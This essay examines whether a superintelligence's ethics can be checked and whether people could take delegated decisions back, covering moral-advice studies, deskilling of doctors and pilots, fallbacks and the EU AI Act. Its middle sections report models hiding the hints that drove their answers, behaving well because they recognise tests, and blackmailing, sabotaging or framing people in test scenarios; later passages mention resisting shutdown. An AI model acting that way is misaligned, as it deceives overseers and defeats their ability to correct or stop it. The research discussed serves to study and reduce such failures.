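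Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because his argument depends on many plausible claims all being true. For example, six independent claims that are each 82% likely have about a 30% chance of all being true (0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30). He also admits that the argument may not cover a system whose goal is simple enough to specify exactly, such as making paperclips of one precise shape and alloy.

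The standard reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence in this sense is skill at finding means, and a system can excel at that without having good ends. Petersen answers that the line between means and ends is blurry when a goal is vague. That seems right, but it doesn't show that an intelligent system would be ethical. A clever burglar may know exactly what a homeowner wants and feel no need to respect it. Similarly, many people use contraception even though they know that natural selection shaped them to reproduce.

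The orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence wouldn't rule out bad goals in a superintelligence, but not that superintelligences will have them. To tell whether a particular system's goals were good, people would need evidence about that system, which Petersen's 30% figure doesn't provide.

### How people rate AI moral advice

Aharoni and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults pairs of moral evaluations, one by GPT-4 and one by a person, without identifying the sources. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as better on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. When told that a computer had written one of each pair, they guessed which one more often than chance, possibly because it seemed better.

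The human answers in that study came from students. Dillion and colleagues (2025) made a more demanding comparison, using 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the New York Times. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

These results show that people like the advice, which is a reason to expect them to follow it. But the results aren't good evidence that the advice is right, because the raters were ordinary people using their own moral judgement. If a system's ethics were better than theirs in ways they couldn't recognise, their ratings wouldn't reflect it. They might also miss subtle errors in a fluent answer.

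Models look less capable on harder tests. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compared six models with people who weren't philosophers. The models generally did better on 12 standard moral dilemmas, for which 22 people supplied the human answers. But on new scenarios that buried the morally important facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. In standard dilemmas the important facts are already picked out, whereas a system working from a hospital's records would have to find them itself.

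Models also draw on a narrower range of values than people do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) sorted the reasons people and models gave for their moral judgements into 60 values. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the values in models' reasons, compared with 35.2% in people's. A narrow range isn't necessarily a fault, since some of the reasons people give are bad. But a society that consulted the same few models about everything might gradually stop hearing some considerations that matter to many of its members.

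### Whether models give their real reasons

Judging a system by its reasons works only if the reasons it gives are the ones it acts on. Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic tested this in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in only 25% of these cases, and that of DeepSeek's R1 model in 39%.

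The kidney system might have the same fault. If it changed its decision because a patient's file said he had donated money to the hospital, it might still explain the decision with a page about years of life gained.

Those models are now old, and the questions were easy enough to answer without much written reasoning. Written reasoning should reveal more on tasks that a model can't do without it. But that protection seems to be weakening. In December, the head of Anthropic's interpretability team reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

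Lindsey's team wants to inspect models' internal activity directly. This has already helped with the related problem that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests, partly because it had become much better at noticing them. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey's team altered the model's internal activity to suppress that awareness during a pre-release audit, so auditors could see how it behaved when it was less likely to suspect a test. This required first finding the part of its activity that represented being tested, and nobody has found a part that represents having sound ethics.

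### How far alignment training carries over

If people can't inspect a system's ethics, they might judge the system by how its developers trained it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence on this. The researchers tested mainly older Claude models in fictional situations where a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average.

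The researchers trained copies of the model on different examples and measured the results. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI behaves well in situations like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
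| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| The AI advises people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour thus had far more effect when they included reasons. The advice examples are the most encouraging because they looked nothing like the tests. In them a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, yet the model trained on them behaved better when it faced a dilemma itself. That model also did best on a broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values it wants Claude to have.

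Training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably also helped. In one set of experiments, it cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the material wasn't designed around the tests.

Good scores were misleading when the training resembled the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on situations similar to the test, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. They also say they can't rule out that even their better models would take harmful action in some situations. The reasoning they improved was the explanation a model gives to users, so the results don't show that the model decides for those reasons.

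Other evidence is mixed. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended values they had been trained on beforehand. But in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed fixes for ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

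In December 2026, Lindsey judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the other findings reasonably well. Researchers can often fix a failure they know how to measure, and some methods carry over surprisingly well to new situations, but researchers can't yet reliably predict how far a method will carry over. With ethics, they would also need to know which failures to measure.

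A superintelligence's ethics would be harder to check, because some situations are too dangerous to test. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), separates inputs on which an AI system couldn't successfully go rogue from "dangerous inputs", on which it could. Developers can observe and correct its behaviour on the safe inputs, but they need it to behave well on the dangerous ones the first time. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is fairly positive about current models but still very worried about future systems. He says he would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical human, though it would be close.

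### What comprehension would add

Two systems can behave identically for years and have very different ethics. Suppose one kidney system favours the patients who stand to gain the most years of life, and another favours those who will earn the most money. Younger patients usually have more of both ahead of them, so the two systems might disagree about only one case in 1,000. The chance that 100 test cases would include at least one disagreement is

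1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 cases, and somebody would still have to recognize the odd decision as a moral error. If a new drug then gave retired patients an extra 20 years after a transplant, the first system would start choosing more of them, while the second would keep passing them over.

A doctor who understood how the second system decided could object before it chose any patients. She could also predict what it would do when the new drug arrived. This is roughly the ability Hills thinks Eleanor lacks, and it's more valuable with a superintelligence, which would probably face many situations unlike any people had tested.

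Understanding a system's ethical reasoning wouldn't settle whether it was sound. Two doctors could understand the first system perfectly and still disagree about whether years of life should count for so much. But they would know what they were disagreeing about, and a hospital board or a parliament could decide. If they knew only that the system had behaved well so far, they would have to hope that they could accept its reasons.

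People can get part of this benefit without reading a system's internal activity. They could give the kidney system pairs of records that differ in one fact, such as income, and see whether its choice changes. If it does, income is affecting the decision, whatever explanation the system gives. This test works only for facts that somebody thinks to vary, and it works less well if the system can detect that the records are fake.

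## Whether people could take decisions back

Suppose a hospital discovered that its kidney allocation system had been favouring high earners and wanted to take the decisions back. It would need the right to stop using the system, the technical means to do so, and staff who could take over the work.

### The right, the means and the ability

In a hypothetical benefits agency, an AI system decides 2,000 hardship claims a day. The contract lets the agency cancel at 30 days' notice, and its engineers can switch the system off in a minute. In the first year, the agency still employs 300 caseworkers, who could take over within a week. Ten years later, the agency still has the right to cancel and the means to switch the system off, but it can no longer take the decisions back, because only 20 caseworkers are left and most of them have only ever checked the system's answers.

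People would probably lose the skill to make these decisions before they lost the right to take them back, because skills fade without practice. A contract clause is still valid after ten years of disuse, and a switch needs only an occasional test. Caseworkers need to decide claims to stay skilled, and the system now decides those claims.

The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 is an extreme example. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected and left the crew to fly by hand. They had full authority and working controls, but they stalled the aircraft, which hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* notes that the accident report listed the crew's lack of training in manual flying at high altitude as a contributing cause. It connects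 the crash with the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", one of which is that a machine designed to improve people's performance can erode their abilities.

Delegating a decision doesn't by itself prevent people from taking it back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They count a loss of human influence as permanent only when there is no realistic way to restore it. By that standard, the benefits agency's loss wouldn't be permanent, because it could hire and train caseworkers. It is unclear how long that would take and who would go without money in the meantime.

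### Doctors who work with AI

The most direct evidence that professionals lose skill by working with AI comes from four Polish clinics. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) followed 19 doctors who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The tool ran only on some days, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

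Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the tool in roughly the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

Other things might explain the drop. The study didn't randomly assign patients to the "before" and "after" groups, and the number of examinations nearly doubled in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more people from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study didn't record how long they spent looking, and the Stanford gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou considers this omission important in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). The true drop could plausibly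 be anything from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A less noticed figure makes the result harder to interpret. On the days when the tool was running, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is lower than their unassisted rate before it arrived, though the difference could be chance. If the doctors had lost skill, they now needed the tool for

25.3 − 22.4 = 2.9 patients in every 100,

and were still no better off than before they had it. They would have become dependent on something that had done them no good. But perhaps the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, in ways that adjusting for age and sex didn't capture. In that case both rates would have fallen and the doctors might have lost little.

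*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of how doctors perform after they stop using an AI tool. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using the tool, while using it, and after giving it up. The outcome measured was the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

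| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards than at the start. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain almost vanished once Pedersen and colleagues took account of which doctor had done each examination. They suggest that the drop in the Polish doctors' unassisted detection may have been temporary, since those doctors were still using AI on other days. If so, skill would return fairly soon after people stop using the tool, which would make it easier to take decisions back. But the experienced Norwegians got no benefit from the tool, so they may never have relied on it, and some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

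Other evidence is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal Endoscopy, calls a longer study of AI-assisted colonoscopy reassuring. None of this research covers doctors who have worked with AI for their whole careers, the doctors a hospital would have to rely on in 2045.

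Margaret Zhou's unit tried an AI tool for three months, found no significant benefit, and stopped using it. Reversing the decision was easy because the unit had hardly begun to depend on the tool.

### What pilots forget

Airlines have used cockpit automation for decades, so pilots give a better idea of its long-term effects. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and removed the automation piece by piece. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls fairly well, though most seldom practised without automation.

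They did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, seven of the 16 missed the point where they should have broken off the landing, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Casner and colleagues also secretly introduced instrument faults. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't work out what. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times.

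In one study, pilots whose minds wandered more while they flew made more navigation errors, so watching the automation attentively may preserve some skill. The study had only 16 volunteers, and without earlier tests it can't prove that their skills had declined. Still, it fits research from the 1970s in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand skills but lost much of their procedural knowledge. *Flying the Needles* (2016) found that recent practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well 126 airline pilots flew a manual approach.

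If government decisions are more like navigating than steering, the skills people would need to take them back are the ones that fade faster. A minister would remember how to chair a meeting and sign a bill, but she might have forgotten how to tell that a forecast was wrong.

### Handing over personal judgements

No comparable study has tested whether people lose *moral* skill by relying on AI. The nearest evidence concerns how often they hand over judgements about their own lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, that replaced users' moral judgements with the model's, or in which users handed over actions that ought to express their own values.

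Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The other two kinds were less common, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In one pattern, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them, and immediately asked for the next.

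Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since transcripts seldom show what users did next. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, they found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% (roughly 270), for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it because it didn't sound like them. They found signs that users had come to hold false beliefs in 0.048% (roughly 720). Both rates are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice don't always return to say so. Claude models classified the conversations, and when checked against human ratings, their classifications usually agreed closely.

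Two other results matter more for reversibility than the rates do. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. People who enjoy handing over a judgement are unlikely to ask for it back, and a company that trains its models on users' approval could encourage people to hand over more.

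Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as a loss of power only when people needed it to see their situation accurately, to judge it by their own values, or to act on that judgement. In their view, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off. This distinction is useful for deciding which skills a society should try to preserve. The benefits agency could let its staff forget how to calculate a payment by hand, but somebody there should still be able to tell whether a family is in hardship.

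### Whether AI systems would hand decisions back

People might not have to take decisions back, because the systems might return them. Cleo Nardo, a writer on AI safety, argued in August 2026 that this is likely enough to plan for, even after people have handed over both decisions and trust. Nardo gives several reasons why a system might do it:

- It might conclude that the handoff was a mistake by people's own standards, for instance because too few of them had agreed to it or because the emergency that prompted it was less serious than they thought.
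- It might have finished a limited job, such as getting the world past a dangerous period, and leave the next stage to people.
- It might be unable to go further without becoming more capable or entering unfamiliar situations, and be unable to make itself trustworthy under those conditions.
- It might discover that its own values were bad, or that bad values were spreading among AI systems, and still be honest enough to step down.

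Nardo concludes that people shouldn't dismantle their decision-making institutions during a handoff. Nardo also expects people to be busy advising the systems on subjects such as philosophy and telling the systems what people value.

A commenter on Nardo's essay objected that reviewing proposals wouldn't keep people able to govern, because judging someone else's solution doesn't exercise the ability to come up with options, rank them, choose under pressure and see the choice through. People can judge difficult work because they once did similar work themselves, so a generation of reviewers would rely on experience that it wasn't replacing. Their reviews could still sound competent long after they had lost the ability to produce comparable work. If the AI systems performed well, the problem would get worse, because no failures would expose the loss and keeping capable people in reserve would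 look like a waste of money.

The study of pilots partly supports the objection. Supervising the flight computer was supposed to keep pilots' navigation skills sharp, but for many it didn't. Those who paid attention did better, which suggests that serious review preserves some skill.

A well-meaning system could answer the objection by preparing people before it left. It might hand back control of one ministry at a time over ten years, letting officials make mistakes while it could still correct them. That would work for a system that had finished its job, but one that found its values going wrong might have to leave within days, and people would have reason to distrust any training it had given them. Nardo's last reason is the least dependable, because it requires a system with bad values to be reliably honest about them.

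### What a tested fallback is worth

A fallback is another way to do a system's work, which people keep ready in case they have to stop using the system. American hospitals run their emergency generators for at least half an hour every month, because a generator left unused for years may not start.

Suppose the benefits agency learns that its system has been treating one group of claimants unfairly, and that a trustworthy replacement would take 200 days to install. The exit cost is what the agency and its claimants would lose during those 200 days, plus the cost of the transition. In the first case, the agency has no fallback. In the second, it has kept 60 caseworkers, who decide one claim in ten by hand, and an older, simpler program that can handle the straightforward claims.

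| | No fallback | Tested fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per day from late payments, errors and wages | $500,000 | $150,000 |
| Loss over 200 days | $100 million | $30 million |
| Recruitment, training and rebuilding records | $20 million | $5 million |
| Exit cost | $120 million | $35 million |

If the fallback costs $10 million a year, it saves $85 million each time the agency has to withdraw the system. On those figures it pays for itself only if the chance of needing it in a given year is above

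10 ÷ 85 ≈ 12%.

A manager who expected to need it once in 20 years would save money by abolishing it, and most managers probably would.

The fallback also changes the agency's choices, which that calculation leaves out. Suppose claimants would suffer $60 million of harm if the agency kept the unfair system running until the replacement was ready. Without a fallback, leaving costs $120 million, so the agency would stay and put up with the unfairness. With one, leaving costs $35 million, so the agency would leave. In effect, people have to tolerate bad behaviour up to the cost of leaving, and the fallback lowers that limit by more than two-thirds. It also gives the supplier a reason to fix problems before the agency leaves.

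Fallbacks fail mainly because nobody tests them properly. A realistic test means switching the main system off on an ordinary working day. In this example, doing that once a month would cost about $1.8 million a year and delay some claimants' payments. There would be constant pressure to test on quiet days instead. A fallback will also apply outdated rules if nobody updates it when the rules change.

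As a superintelligent system improves, the daily loss from returning its decisions to caseworkers grows, even if the caseworkers remain as good as before. The best fallback might then be an earlier AI system that people had studied for longer. Using it would reduce the loss, but it might share the new system's faults if one had helped to build the other.

### Paying people to practise

Aviation regulators already try to preserve skills that automation has made rare. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration that pilots should keep up their manual flying and continually check whether the automation's outputs are reasonable. The paper recommends that surgeons do something similar, and that hospitals periodically assess how well surgeons work without AI.

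The drawback is that people do some of the work worse than the system would. They can often avoid this by doing the work before the system does. A radiologist could read one scan in 20 on her own and write down her conclusion before the system reads it too. The patient still gets the benefit of the system, so the practice takes only her time, and the hospital gets a running comparison of her readings with the system's. This doesn't work for decisions that nobody can revise a minute later, such as where to send an ambulance.

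Practice doesn't help if it covers the wrong things. In the simulator study, pilots whose training had included puzzling instrument readings handled the faults no better than the others, possibly because they had practised only a few familiar ones. An agency that gave its caseworkers the easy claims would have the same problem, so it should choose the claims at random. A finance ministry would get better practice from writing one department's budget from scratch every year than from commenting on all of the system's drafts.

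Practice also requires someone to have learned the skill first. Young caseworkers who have never decided a claim need training, which costs far more than a refresher course.

### Several independent suppliers

A government that buys from two AI companies can drop one without shutting down any services, but only if both are already doing real work. A supplier that has never handled a claim can't be relied on to take over. The government therefore has to pay for two contracts, two sets of connections to its records, and two teams who know how to run the systems.

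The protection is weaker if the two systems can fail for the same reason, such as a shared data centre or a common flaw in their training. Shared moral blind spots would be harder to notice than a shared data centre. Two systems trained on much the same human writing might neglect the same group of claimants, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

Even two truly independent suppliers would protect people only from the discretion of one company or system, and not from their need for AI.

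### Expiry dates and reserved decisions

If a system's authority over hardship claims expires after three years, someone has to argue for renewing it, rather than for ending it as they would under a permanent arrangement. Utah's agreement with Nolla, the company whose AI prescribes acne treatments, runs for only twelve months. The drawbacks of expiry dates are regular reviews and some reluctance among suppliers to invest in a service that may end.

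Renewal can easily become a habit. When the US Congress expanded surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, it set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept extending the expanded power to collect business records until 2020, when it let the expansion lapse. An expiry date for an AI system would be an even weaker safeguard if the people voting on it couldn't manage without the system. Refusing would mean losing the system immediately, so they would renew. A legislature could guard against this by requiring the agency that uses the system to switch to its fallback for a week before each renewal, so that members knew what a refusal would involve.

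Reserving some decisions for people goes further, because the system never makes them. Criminal sentences and declarations of war are natural candidates. The drawback is that people will sometimes decide worse than the system would have. For example, a prisoner might serve two extra years because a judge was tired.

A decision reserved for people can also become a formality if the person making it sees only the system's briefing, or has got into the habit of approving whatever looks normal. Judges could be required to write down a provisional sentence before reading the system's recommendation, which would at least show how often the recommendation changed their minds. People also get no practice at a decision that comes up once in a decade, and if a country reserved only the gravest decisions, the people responsible for them might never have made smaller ones.

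### Reporting what people have delegated

Dependence on AI systems can build up through thousands of sensible steps without anyone tracking the total. Public reporting would let voters and legislators see it. The most useful report would give, for each important service, the share of decisions that an AI system makes in practice, how often people overrule it, how long the service could run without it, and when someone last tested this.

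Compiling this report would take staff time, and its details would interest enemies as much as voters. A government might publish that its power grid could run for six hours without AI and keep the reasons secret. The larger weakness is that organisations would report whatever looks best. An agency could truthfully state that a person signs every decision, even if that person signs 400 a day. Figures from an actual shutdown are harder to present misleadingly than descriptions of who is in charge, which is a good reason to centre the report on the test result.

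These safeguards support one another, and several are nearly useless alone. People can't realistically enforce an expiry date without a fallback, and they have to practise using the fallback to keep it workable. All of these safeguards are much easier to set up before people depend on a system, while the experienced staff are still there, so any delay in building superintelligence could be used to put them in place.

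### The rules that exist

The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they run, according to *Article 14* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. High-risk systems include many that help decide on jobs, credit, public benefits and policing. The Act's text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that overseers be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

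When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, the Act also generally requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before the organisation using the system can act on it. There are exceptions for some police and border work.

These provisions protect people's right to take decisions back and the means to do it, but they do less to ensure that people can still make those decisions themselves. Organisations that use high-risk systems must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but supervising a system takes different competence from doing its work. The Act doesn't require a benefits agency to show that it could decide claims with the system switched off.

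The duties for high-risk systems also don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but they will also install many systems in the meantime, and oversight is harder to add once an organisation has built its work around a system.

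Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the result.

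Because the law covers only decisions made by automated systems alone, organisations have a reason to add a person who approves everything. The EU's highest court partly closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score in deciding whether to lend. The law therefore takes some account of who really decides, but it works one complaint at a time. A refused borrower can ask a bank employee to look again, and the bank needs only enough skilled staff to handle the few who ask.

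Companies have begun to write rules for their models to follow. Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for consultation in September 2026. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, described the code to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task if they can complete it only by getting around the rules.

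*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) says that the 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 onwards and that Microsoft hasn't used it in training so far. Even a model trained on the draft might not follow its rules in situations unlike its training. If the training did work, it would remove one serious obstacle to taking decisions back, which is a system's resistance to being switched off. The benefits agency's system would have stopped immediately without resisting, but switching it off would have left 2,000 people a day waiting for decisions from 20 caseworkers.
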